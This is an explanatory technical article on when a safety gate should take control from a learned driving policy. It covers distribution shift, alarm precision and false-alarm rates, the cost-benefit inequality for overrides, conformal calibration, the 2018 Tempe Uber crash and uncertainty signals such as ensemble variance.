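# When to override a learned driving policy: uncertainty, failure prediction and safety gates

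## Learned driving policies, gates and fallbacks

A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns sensor readings, or a description of the scene, into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. Engineers can pair the policy with a gate, a separate mechanism that decides, moment by moment, whether the policy keeps control of the car or a fallback takes over. The fallback may be a person, a backup controller, a recovery manoeuvre or a stop. An override occurs each time the gate takes control away from the policy. Some papers call the gate an intervention policy or a gating agent.

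### How a policy learns to drive

Conventional self-driving software is a chain of modules that detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a path. An error early in the chain can grow as it passes through later modules. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) surveys the alternative, in which a single network learns to map images directly to actions. The two main ways to train such a network are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, it learns to reproduce what an expert driver did in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, and training strengthens behavior that earned a high reward. The network can output a list of points for the car to reach at set times, a profile of speed and curvature, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake.

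Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which combine a model that processes images and text with a component that produces actions. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes one such model, Nvidia's Alpamayo. It takes images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and first generates a chain of reasoning that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network then starts from random noise and refines it step by step into acceleration and curvature values, using the first network's internal state. Software converts those values into a path. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), version 1.5 keeps this design and adds a round of reinforcement learning to make the written reasoning and the driving consistent with each other.

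### Why it can fail without notice

Imitation learning reduces a policy's error in the situations the expert encountered, but once the policy is driving, its own actions take it into others. A careful human rarely drifts half a metre toward the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from that position. A policy that does drift there has little to imitate, so it makes more errors and drifts further. This mismatch between the training inputs and the inputs on the road is called distribution shift. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a simulator study, concludes that a low error on held-out recordings is necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability.

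*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies the problem. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured on the expert's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a drive of T steps. Roughly, each of the T steps carries a chance ε of a first mistake, after which the policy may be in unfamiliar territory and go wrong at every remaining step, up to T of them. If ε is one in a thousand and T is 200 steps, or 20 seconds at ten decisions a second, the policy would average 0.2 mistakes per drive if one mistake did not lead to others; the bound allows 40. That is a worst case, but on some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

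Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the policy drive, has the expert label the states it reaches, and retrains on all the data collected so far. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. Reinforcement learning also trains on the policy's own states, but *OPTED* (2026) notes that it typically needs orders of magnitude more interaction than supervised learning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the drive, even in control systems that look benign. Plain imitation avoids this if the expert's data are spread out enough.

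At least at junctions, current driving models do much worse in closed-loop simulators, where the car's actions change what it meets next, than when they plan from recorded frames. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six leading models on ordinary turns. Four of them had scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades a four-second plan made from a recorded frame, and their plans for turns succeeded 86–95% of the time. In closed-loop simulators, the six models passed 36% of turns on average, even under a more lenient rule. The researchers also directly measured how one model drifted from the human path. Inside junctions, its plan left a one-metre corridor around that path on 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human driver's positions, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving.

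Small heading errors can trigger failures. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry, models failed a fifth to a third of the turns they normally pass, though the harmful direction depended on the model. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. They also started each turn on one simulator from eight slightly different positions. On turns that a model passed from some starts and failed from others, the car's heading ten metres before the junction was a poor predictor of failure. Four in five runs were within 2° of the heading of runs that would pass, and two in five of these close runs failed.

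The same mismatch occurs in traffic. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) found that near-collisions were frequent when SimLingo, a camera-based VLA, drove in closed loop but scarce in its training data. Collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes. In all these cases the policy keeps outputting a path in the usual format, and plain imitation training doesn't teach it to signal when the path is no longer good, so something else has to detect the problem.

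### The switching equation

Write s for the current state, L(s) for the action the learned policy would take and F(s) for the action of the fallback. The gate is a function g(s) whose value is either 0 or 1, and the car executes

action = (1 − g(s)) · L(s) + g(s) · F(s).

When g(s) is 0, the second term vanishes and the policy drives, and when g(s) is 1, the fallback drives. Their actions are never blended, because g(s) is always either 0 or 1.

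DAgger uses an earlier, related equation, which optionally lets the expert drive a fraction β of the time while collecting data. This is a rough kind of gate, but it chooses the driver at random, regardless of the state. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human expert makes the choice, and g is 1 exactly when the expert judges that the car has left the set of safe states. The policy there acts on an observation, while the expert and the gate act on the full state, so a gate may use information that the policy never receives.

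### One override from start to finish

A gate computes a signal, a number meant to rise as failure approaches, and compares it with a threshold. The signal might be the disagreement among several trained copies of the policy, or an estimated chance of a crash. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a method for robots that can call on a human supervisor, sets the threshold according to the supervisor's availability. If the supervisor is willing to answer requests on 1% of time steps, the threshold is the level that the signal exceeded on 1% of the states the robot has already visited. This keeps the supervisor's workload predictable, but it does not show whether those 1% of states are the dangerous ones.

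Control switches once the signal crosses the threshold, but the switch takes time. Hoque and colleagues include this delay in the supervisor's burden, C · (L + I), where C is the number of switches to the human, L (here) is the delay of each switch in time steps, and I is the number of time steps the human then spends in control. After the switch, the fallback tries to steer the car to safety.

The gate needs a separate test for handing control back. With a single threshold, a signal hovering around it would flip control back and forth, and Kelly and colleagues point out that switching between two controllers can destabilise a vehicle even when each is stable alone. *ThriftyDAgger* therefore makes the return threshold stricter than the takeover threshold. The estimated risk must fall below its median over past states, and the robot's proposed action must be close to what the human is doing.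 With a similar design, *LazyDAgger* (2021) cut switches between robot and human by up to 79% compared with an earlier method, in tests on simulated control tasks and fabric handling.

### Who operates the gate, and when

In human-gated control, a person watches and decides when to switch. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car weaving between simulated obstacles, with an expert who took over by turning a steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. Ordinary driver assistance is also human-gated. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of everyday driving with such systems and counted 1,793 returns to manual control in 162 hours, for many reasons that were often presumably harmless. Human gating requires constant attention, which is tiring and prevents one person from overseeing many vehicles.

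In agent-gated (also called robot-gated) control, a program decides when to switch control. It may use a hand-chosen signal such as uncertainty, or learn from people when to switch. Xue, An and Yan train a gate that learns this way in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, as do Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*.

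Much of this literature concerns gates that operate only during training, and its results are easily mistaken for claims about cars on the road. A training-time gate keeps the half-trained policy from crashing and determines which corrections enter the dataset, so delaying a takeover can be useful. Zhong and colleagues observe that taking over too early deprives the policy of the hard situations it most needs to learn from, while taking over too late leaves the expert unable to correct the error. A gate on the road does not collect training data, so it should let the policy continue only if the policy is likely to drive well or the fallback would do worse.

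Some gates can be used both during training and on the road afterward. Kelly and colleagues recorded how much the copies of the policy disagreed whenever the expert took the wheel. They averaged the later values and proposed the result as a threshold for handing over to a more conservative controller on the road. *ThriftyDAgger* can also run after training if a supervisor is still available. Xue and colleagues use their gate only during training, and their finished policy drives without human involvement.

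Companies already run separate checks in vehicles on the road. Waymo (2026) describes an independent, AI-based onboard layer that monitors every path its driving system proposes, and NVIDIA pairs the end-to-end system that contains Alpamayo with a safety-certified system.

### Gates and filters

A filter also sits between the policy and the wheels, but it adjusts the policy's action instead of switching to the fallback. If the policy outputs 6° of steering and only 4° is safe, a filter can pass on 4°, whereas a gate would hand the car to the fallback. Control engineers use "safety filter" for both. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Model Predictive Shielding is a gate in the sense used here. It simulates one more step of the main policy followed by the backup manoeuvre, lets the policy continue if that whole sequence stays safe and ends in a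 safe resting set, and otherwise runs the backup. A Backup Control Barrier Function is a filter in the narrow sense. It solves a small optimisation problem at every step and outputs the permitted action u that minimises ‖u − u₀‖², where u₀ is the policy's original action. This requires safety constraints in a form a computer can apply to individual actions, whereas a gate can use any signal, including a person's unease.

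### Measuring a gate

A false alarm is an override when the policy would not have failed, and a miss is a failure that the gate did not flag. To count both, testers usually let the gate raise alarms without overriding the policy, because an override hides what the policy would have done next.

In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on the internal representations of driving policies. On a policy called DriveTransformer, it flagged 30% of the frames that preceded a failure and 5% of the others. The table below applies these rates to an invented set of 10,000 frames, 500 of them failure frames, and sorts the frames by whether the monitor raised an alarm and whether a failure followed within two seconds.

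| | Failure follows | No failure follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 150 hits | 475 false alarms |
| No alarm | 350 misses | 9,025 correct silences |

Recall is the share of failure frames that the monitor flags, here 150 of 500, or 30%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 150 of 625, or 24%. Precision depends heavily on how rare failures are. With the same monitor but 50 failure frames instead of 500, it drops to about 3%.

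AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random failure case above a random safe case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The *SRP* monitor reached 0.833 on DriveTransformer, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when failures are rare, was 0.261. A monitor can also get a high AUROC by recognizing turns rather than failures. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), one kind of failure was a heading that departed from the expert's, which happens mostly in turns. The driving command alone scored 0.795.

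Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure. Liang and colleagues average it over all failures, counting a miss as zero. They report 0.7 seconds for DriveTransformer and 1.1 and 1.2 seconds for two other policies, but they chose the thresholds on the test routes. At 50 km/h, a car covers about ten metres in 0.7 seconds. An early warning also has to work without signs that the driver is already taking over. When Wang and colleagues withheld those signals from models forecasting human takeovers, every baseline scored close to the base rate.

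They also report false alarms per hour, which is closer to what a passenger would notice. At 20 frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one wrongly flagged frame per second on average. Those frames come in clumps, so there would be fewer separate overrides than flagged frames, but a rate that looks small per frame can still be intolerable in a car.

Wrong-way driving and dangerous zones will test every kind of gate. The policy's output may look steady while the car is going the wrong way, and the policy may be handling nearby hazards correctly in a dangerous zone. Xue and colleagues present one simulated drive in which a gate based on uncertainty missed a moment of wrong-way travel, and a gate based on predicted failure triggered a request for human help near a dangerous zone when the car was safe.

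## When an override does more good than harm

An alarm justifies taking control only if the fallback would do better than the policy. Let p be the probability of a crash in the next few seconds if the policy keeps control, and q the probability over the same period if the fallback takes over. Let H be the harm a crash would do, and c the cost of switching, which includes the delay, the discomfort and the demand on a human driver's attention. On average, leaving the policy in control costs pH, while an override costs qH + c. An override is therefore worthwhile when

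(p − q) · H > c.

Suppose a crash counts as 10,000 units of harm and a switch to the fallback as 50. On an icy bend, the policy might have a 2% chance of crashing (p) and the fallback a 1.9% chance (q), because neither can do much about the ice. Overriding there prevents one crash per thousand switches, or 10 units of harm per switch, which is less than the 50 the switch causes. If the policy is instead drifting toward a parked car, p might be 1% and q only 0.1%, because the fallback would almost always brake in time. Overriding then prevents 90 units of harm per switch. A gate that overrode the policy whenever p passed 1.5% would switch on the icy bend but not near the parked car, which is the wrong choice in both cases.

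A signal such as uncertainty can at best track p. The gate's designer also needs an estimate of q, and a state that is hard for the policy is often hard for the fallback too.

### What goes into H and c

The harm from a collision depends on speed. Popov, Strigini and colleagues use 15 metres per second (54 km/h) as the speed above which a collision between cars is likely to cause severe injuries (*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, 2025). If the fallback would brake and hit the obstacle more slowly, its harm H_F is smaller than the policy's harm H_L, and the comparison is between p · H_L and q · H_F + c. Braking can then be worthwhile even when a crash is certain either way. Popov and colleagues also model hazards that resolve themselves, as when a braking car ahead speeds up again. Such hazards should not count toward p.

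*Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) adds up three penalties at each time step: one for what happens on the road, one for having a particular driver in control, and one for any change of driver. The third depends on who was driving a moment ago, so the best choice can differ between two identical road situations. The method minimises the total over the whole drive, so it can reject an override that would help now but require another switch two seconds later. The simple inequality does not account for that later switch.

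A gate also adds little if one controller is better almost everywhere. *Flip-Team* (2026) reports that, on a simulated steering task, its switching rule cut the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with leaving the automation in charge, but using the human controller all the time cut it by 17.64%.

### Rescues and disruptions

An override can rescue a drive that was about to fail, and it can also ruin one that was going well. Let r be the share of failing drives that the fallback rescues, and d the share of successful drives that it ruins. The fallback's failure rate is then q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)d, so

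p − q = pr − (1 − p)d.

If switching has no penalty of its own, an override helps when p > d/(r + d), where p is the probability of failure without it, r is the fraction of failing runs it rescues and d is the fraction of successful runs it ruins. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) derive this condition in *The Intervention Paradox* for language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They trained a critic to predict whether an agent would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. One agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark fell by about 26 percentage points, while another's hardly changed. On simulated household tasks, where an agent failed 89% of the time, interventions based on the same critic raised the success rate by 2.8 points. They rescued about 12% of failing runs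 and ruined 56% of successful ones, so the break-even failure rate was 82%, below the agent's actual rate.

After an alarm, the relevant p is the alarm's precision, which is the failure rate among alarmed cases. *MOON* (2026) gives figures for agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. After an alarm, its recovery method rescued 43.7% of the runs that would have failed and broke 44.7% of those that would have succeeded. To rescue more runs than the method broke, the alarms had to be right slightly more than half the time, and they were right 71% of the time. These rates will not carry over to cars, whose fallbacks may be far less disruptive, but a driving alarm is also far less likely to be right.

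### Rare failures and false alarms

A monitor that takes ten readings a second takes 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, it makes 1,800 false flags an hour. If the policy fails once in ten hours and the monitor should flag the last two seconds before the failure, there are 20 readings to catch. With 30% recall, about what Liang and colleagues measured on one policy, the monitor catches 6. Over the same ten hours it makes about 18,000 false flags, or 3,000 for every correct one.

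Perfect recall would raise the number of true readings from 6 to 20, but false readings would still far outnumber them. The false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.0017% to produce no more false readings than the current 6 true ones. A car that failed once in ten hours would also be far from ready for the road. Popov and colleagues put the target for matching an average German driver at fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours. At one failure per 100,000 hours, the same monitor would produce 180 million false readings for its 6 true ones.

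*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied the same reasoning to warnings for human drivers. Some detectors also raise many false alarms. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tested how well general-purpose AI models warn of hazards in video clips. Claude Opus 4.7 gave an average of 38.9 false warnings per uneventful driving clip, and its most common error on hazardous driving clips was warning before the risk had begun.

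How much this matters depends on the fallback. If one flagged reading in 3,000 precedes a failure and the fallback rescues 90% of failing drives, an override does more good than harm only if the fallback causes a failure in fewer than about one in 3,300 drives that would have succeeded. Any harm from the switch itself lowers that limit. Easing off the accelerator might meet this standard, but braking hard in dense traffic probably would not.

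When the fallback is a person, false alarms also make the fallback worse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which people who have heard too many false alarms begin to ignore them. A slow or sceptical driver has a higher q, so each false alarm reduces the value of later true alarms.

### Reducing the false alarms

Engineers can require several alarms in a row before control switches. If readings were independent, a 5% error rate would produce three false alarms in a row only about four times an hour. The rule would also block some true alarms. With 30% recall, the chance of three in a row within the two-second window would be about 31%, whereas at least one alarm would be almost certain. In practice, readings are not independent, because a shadow that looks like an obstacle still looks like one a tenth of a second later. The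 rule therefore removes fewer false alarms than it would if they were.

*LSRE* (2025) measured the effect of a similar filter with hysteresis, which means that an alarm starts at one signal level and ends at another. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, the filter reduced the share of wrongly flagged frames from 8.29% to 0.98%. At ten readings a second, there would still be about 350 wrongly flagged frames an hour. Filtering also reduces lead time. On one benchmark, *MOON*'s alarms came a median of 13 steps after the agent had left its path, partly because the system averages its signal over several steps.

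Another reply is to count events instead of readings, because false readings come in clumps. If each clump lasted two seconds, the 18,000 false readings would still amount to 900 false events in ten hours, compared with at most one real failure. Recall also depends on the unit. The monitor that flagged 30% of failure frames gave at least one warning before 49.7% of failures. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that one alarm setting had a false-alarm rate of 5.3% per short interval and 10.0% per longer window, neither of which is a rate per hour of driving.

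Designers can also set a low threshold for a warning chime and a higher one for emergency braking. A chime does little harm, so a small expected benefit justifies it, but emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision and needs stronger evidence. Drivers would learn to ignore very frequent chimes, so the chime's threshold can't be too low.

### Setting the threshold

If the signal accurately estimated p and the other quantities were constant, the system could override whenever p exceeded q + c/H. With q at 0.1% and the earlier values of c and H, that threshold is 0.6%. Most signals are not probabilities, however, so engineers usually choose a fixed threshold by testing it on recorded data, and it may not suit another road. The monitor in *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) produced 0.34 false triggers a minute on one set of ordinary driving recordings. With the same settings, it produced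 7.5 a minute, or one every eight seconds, on highway recordings from a different dataset. Its lane detector relied on a yellow centre line, which those highways did not have. The comparison is rough because the two sets had different frame rates.

A budget instead limits how often the gate may fire, as *ThriftyDAgger* does with calls to its supervisor. Wang and colleagues allowed their forecasting models one false alarm per driving hour. At that limit, the best model caught 28% of the times drivers took back control from driver assistance. A budget keeps the alarms tolerable, but danger does not arrive at a constant rate, so the gate will miss some worthwhile overrides when danger is more frequent.

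An adaptive threshold changes during the drive. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives each drive a total risk budget B, measured as a cost for getting too close to other vehicles. After t of T steps, with C already spent, the next action may cost at most

(B − C)/(T − t) · g,

where g is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the policy's action would cost more, the gate substitutes a safer one. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps and g equal to 1, the limit starts at 0.1 per step. If the car has spent 8 by the halfway point, the limit drops to 0.04.

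In four simple simulated driving environments, this reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Tomashevskiy compared it with a policy that had no gate, so the result does not show that an adaptive threshold beats a fixed one. The method's guarantee assumes that an action within the limit always exists. Tightening the limit in dense traffic makes sense, because density affects p. Tightening it because the car took risks earlier is harder to defend, since those risks do not appear in the override inequality. A car with most of its budget left near the end of a drive could also take larger risks for no good reason.

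### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses a sample of known unsafe situations to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to warning systems. They call a system ε-safe if

Pr(warning | the situation turns out unsafe) ≥ 1 − ε.

In other words, it misses at most a share ε of unsafe situations. The method needs a score that should be higher in safer situations, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. Engineers compute this score for M past situations that turned out unsafe. When a new situation arises, the system counts how many of those M examples have a lower score. Call that number N. Leaving aside ties, which the method breaks at random, the system warns if

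(N + 1)/(M + 1) ≤ 1 − ε.

With 49 unsafe examples and ε set to 3%, the system stays silent only if the new situation scores safer than at least 48 of them. Suppose that the new situation is in fact unsafe, and of the same kind as the examples. It is then equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in one of the two safest places, and the system misses it, is 4%. The general guarantee is

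miss rate ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1),

which here comes to 3% + 2% = 5%. A 5% guarantee requires at least 20 unsafe examples. With fewer, the system has to warn every time. Luo and colleagues contrast this with the usual statistical approach. By their formula, certifying a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence takes about 600 unsafe examples, even if the system misses none of them.

The saving comes partly from a weaker guarantee, which is an average over situations and possible calibration samples. A system could satisfy it while missing 1% of hazards in dry weather and 20% in rain, if rain is uncommon enough. Misses can also be correlated. This matters little to one driver, who may never face two such hazards, but a great deal to a company whose cars could all miss the same one.

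The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new case in with the calibration cases would not change the probability of the whole sequence. In plain terms, the new data must resemble the calibration data. Because the method uses only unsafe examples, the guarantee still holds if such situations become more or less common, but not if the situations themselves look different, as they could in a new city or after the policy is retrained. *MOON* used a conformal threshold to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs. It calibrated the threshold in buildings from its training set, and in unfamiliar buildings the measured rate was 13.0%.

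A limit on misses does not limit false alarms either. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers in a robot-grasping test, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the system raised false alarms in 90–95% of safe cases. They also prove that no system that relies only on this kind of ranking can guarantee a miss rate of ε from M unsafe examples and have a false-alarm rate below 1 − (M + 1)ε. With 49 unsafe examples, guaranteeing a 1% miss rate means false alarms in at least half of all safe cases. On recorded driving from Boston and Singapore, where the score was good, the method kept to its miss-rate bound with a false-alarm rate well below 1%. "Unsafe" in that test meant that another road user came too close, which may be easier to predict than a policy's own mistakes.

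Other methods bound different errors. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) limits the share of successful runs that contain any false alarm. A bound on false alarms does not guarantee that the monitor detects failures, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes about its own monitor. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) bounds the share of unsafe flights in which the warning does not come a set time in advance. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a threshold against limits on both false alarms and missed or late warnings. These methods all concern the alarm and none provides q, so a calibrated gate can still hand control to a fallback that does no better than the learned policy.

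### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph.

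Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, into its software's response to emergencies that required hard braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but the system did not alert them when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

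When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software still did not brake hard. If the maximum braking that Uber allowed could not prevent a crash, the software was designed not to use it just to make the crash less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her. Ignoring the time brakes take to build up force, a simple calculation puts the impact speed below 20 mph if the car had braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² from the moment the software detected the emergency. Uber's software also capped how quickly braking could increase, so even without the delay the car could not have braked that hard in time.

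The delay made the operator the fallback, on the assumption that q in the inequality was low. But the operator was streaming a video and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development, but found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

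Volvo, which built the car, had equipped it with its own automatic braking. This was also off, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the system avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

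After the crash, Uber removed the delay in stages, allowed emergency braking to lessen an impact, and kept Volvo's system on during automated driving. It reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so the result does not show how many false alarms the delay had prevented at the higher speed.

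## Uncertainty as the reason to intervene

In Tempe, a monitor that treated the software's changing labels for the pedestrian as a warning might have raised an alarm sooner. Many gates for learned policies work similarly, switching to the fallback when the policy appears uncertain. This signal is convenient because engineers can compute it while the car drives, without crash data, a map or a list of rules. But the decision to intervene should depend on the chance of a crash, and uncertainty instead reflects how well the training data prepared the policy for the situation.

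### Lack of data, noise and novelty

Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty by what would remove them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a training set that is too small or leaves some situations out, and more data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from things the sensors cannot pick up, so removing it takes better sensing rather than more data. For example, a policy trained only in Arizona has epistemic uncertainty about snow. At a junction where a parked van blocks the view, it has aleatoric uncertainty about what is behind the van.

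Novelty is how much the current input differs from the training data, regardless of what the policy outputs. Novelty and epistemic uncertainty usually rise together, but a policy that ignores the unfamiliar part of an image can still respond correctly to a novel input. For example, a purple lorry may be novel without affecting the steering.

The source of the uncertainty affects whether an override would help. A person used to driving in snow could probably handle it better than a policy trained in Arizona. But when a van blocks the view at a junction, a person can't see past it either, so handing over gains little, and the car should creep forward whoever is driving.

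### Disagreement in an ensemble

Engineers can detect a lack of data by training several copies of the policy, known as an ensemble, and measuring how much their outputs differ. The copies share a design and a training set, but start from different random weights and go through the examples in a different order. They agree where examples are plentiful because every copy has had to fit those examples, but elsewhere nothing in training has pushed them toward the same answer.

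The table gives invented steering angles from five copies in three situations. Negative angles are to the left.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bend | 2.0° | 2.2° | 1.9° | 2.1° | 1.8° | 2.0° | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar bend | 2° | 5° | −1° | 6° | 3° | 3° | 6 |
| Parked car ahead | −6° | −6° | 4° | 4° | 4° | 0° | 24 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. On the unfamiliar bend, the five distances are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 0 degrees. Their squares add up to 30, so the variance is 30/5 = 6. With a threshold of 1, the gate would leave the policy in control on the familiar bend and override it in the other two situations.

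The parked car is a trickier case than the unfamiliar bend. The copies disagree only about which side to pass on, and any one of them might get past safely, but steering at their mean, 0°, would hit the parked car. An override is right if the vehicle follows the mean, and a false alarm if it follows a single copy.

The variance also does not depend on the correct angle. If the familiar bend required 12°, all five copies would be wrong by about 10°, but the variance would still be 0.02.

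A policy that controls both steering and speed has a variance for each. Kelly and colleagues combine the two into a single number, which they call doubt, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With a steering variance of 6 and a speed variance of 2.5, doubt is √(36 + 6.25) = 6.5. The outputs need comparable scales because doubt depends on their units. If steering were measured in radians instead of degrees, its variance would be only 0.002 and would barely affect doubt.

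### Repeated passes with dropout

Running five large networks at once may be too expensive for a car's computer. Dropout produces a similar spread from one network by randomly disabling some of its units. Engineers normally use it only in training, to keep the network from memorising its examples. If they leave it on while the car drives and process the same image T times, they get T slightly different outputs, y₁ to y_T. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, estimate the variance as

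Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ yₜ² − ȳ²,

where ȳ is the mean output and τ is a constant that depends on the training settings. The last two terms are the ordinary variance of the T outputs. The first is the same for every image, so it has no effect on which images score highest. They used 128 passes per image.

They also trained a second network that gave a probability to each of 200 steering angles, spaced a quarter of a degree apart. With probabilities, it is possible to separate a lack of data from noise. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability, and mutual information is

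(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the individual predictions).

With two passes and two possible actions, left and right, one pass might put all its probability on left and the other all of it on right. Each prediction then has an entropy of 0, but their average is fifty-fifty, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is therefore 1 bit, which suggests too little data. If both passes give fifty-fifty, the predictions and their average all have an entropy of 1 bit, so mutual information is 0. In that case, the network has consistently learned that either action is possible.

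Lee and colleagues estimate noise with an extra output, σ². During training, the network minimises

(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²,

where y is the expert's action and μ is the network's. A large σ² shrinks the first term but increases the second, so the network does best when σ² matches the typical squared error for that kind of image.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. If it is trained only on images of ordinary driving, it tends to rebuild ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, use this in a tool called SelfOracle, which squares the difference between each pixel's original and rebuilt values and averages the squares over the image. The result measures novelty, because the autoencoder has no access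 to the policy's output.

Averaging the squared error over the image gives small objects little weight. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a pedestrian who fills 1% of the image comes out wrong by 0.5, the pedestrian adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the mean squared error. Evening light that makes every pixel wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01, four times as much.

### Gates with hand-set and learned thresholds

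EnsembleDAgger (2018), an extension of DAgger, uses an ensemble to decide when a half-trained policy may act during training. It replaces DAgger's random choice between the expert and the policy with two tests. The policy acts only if its mean action is close to the expert's and the variance across the ensemble is below a limit. On a simulated pendulum, the policy sometimes matched the expert by chance in states it had not learned, and the closeness test alone let it act there. The variance test kept it near states in the training data. In 30 repetitions of six training rounds each, the variance test led to no failures, while the closeness test led to some at both thresholds tried. A gate on the road usually has no expert action to compare with, so it can use only the variance test.

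In EnsembleDAgger, the engineer chooses both limits. Kelly and colleagues instead used a learned threshold, the average doubt over the last quarter of the expert's takeovers. They tested it by starting the finished policy from various simulated positions, all at 4–5 metres per second and at most 15° off the direction of the road. The policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre from positions below the threshold, and 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures per kilometre from positions above it. In maps of the road around their test vehicle, tripling the threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and cutting it to a third marked safe areas as dangerous.

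A threshold set at the average triggers the gate late, though. If the doubt values at takeover were spread evenly around their mean, half of the takeovers happened below the threshold, where the gate would not have triggered even though the expert had already seen a reason to take the wheel.

Lee and colleagues learn the threshold by drawing a set of thresholds at random, running a drive with each, and drawing the next set from around the best ones. Their policy steers a simulated one-fifth-scale rally car from camera images. The fallback is the controller the policy learned to imitate, which plans ahead using a model of the car. The training images contain no obstacles, but one appears at test time, and the policy has to hand over in time for the fallback to avoid it.

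Rewarding only success would produce a threshold of zero, because the fallback drives better than the policy. Lee and colleagues therefore give one point for each step that the policy drives and T points for completing the task, where T is the maximum number of steps. If T is 100, a drive that switches after 60 steps and succeeds earns 160 points, while one that never switches and crashes earns at most 100. The method found a threshold that let the fallback avoid the obstacle, but Lee and colleagues report that uncertainty in this simulator "increases far later than would be ideal."

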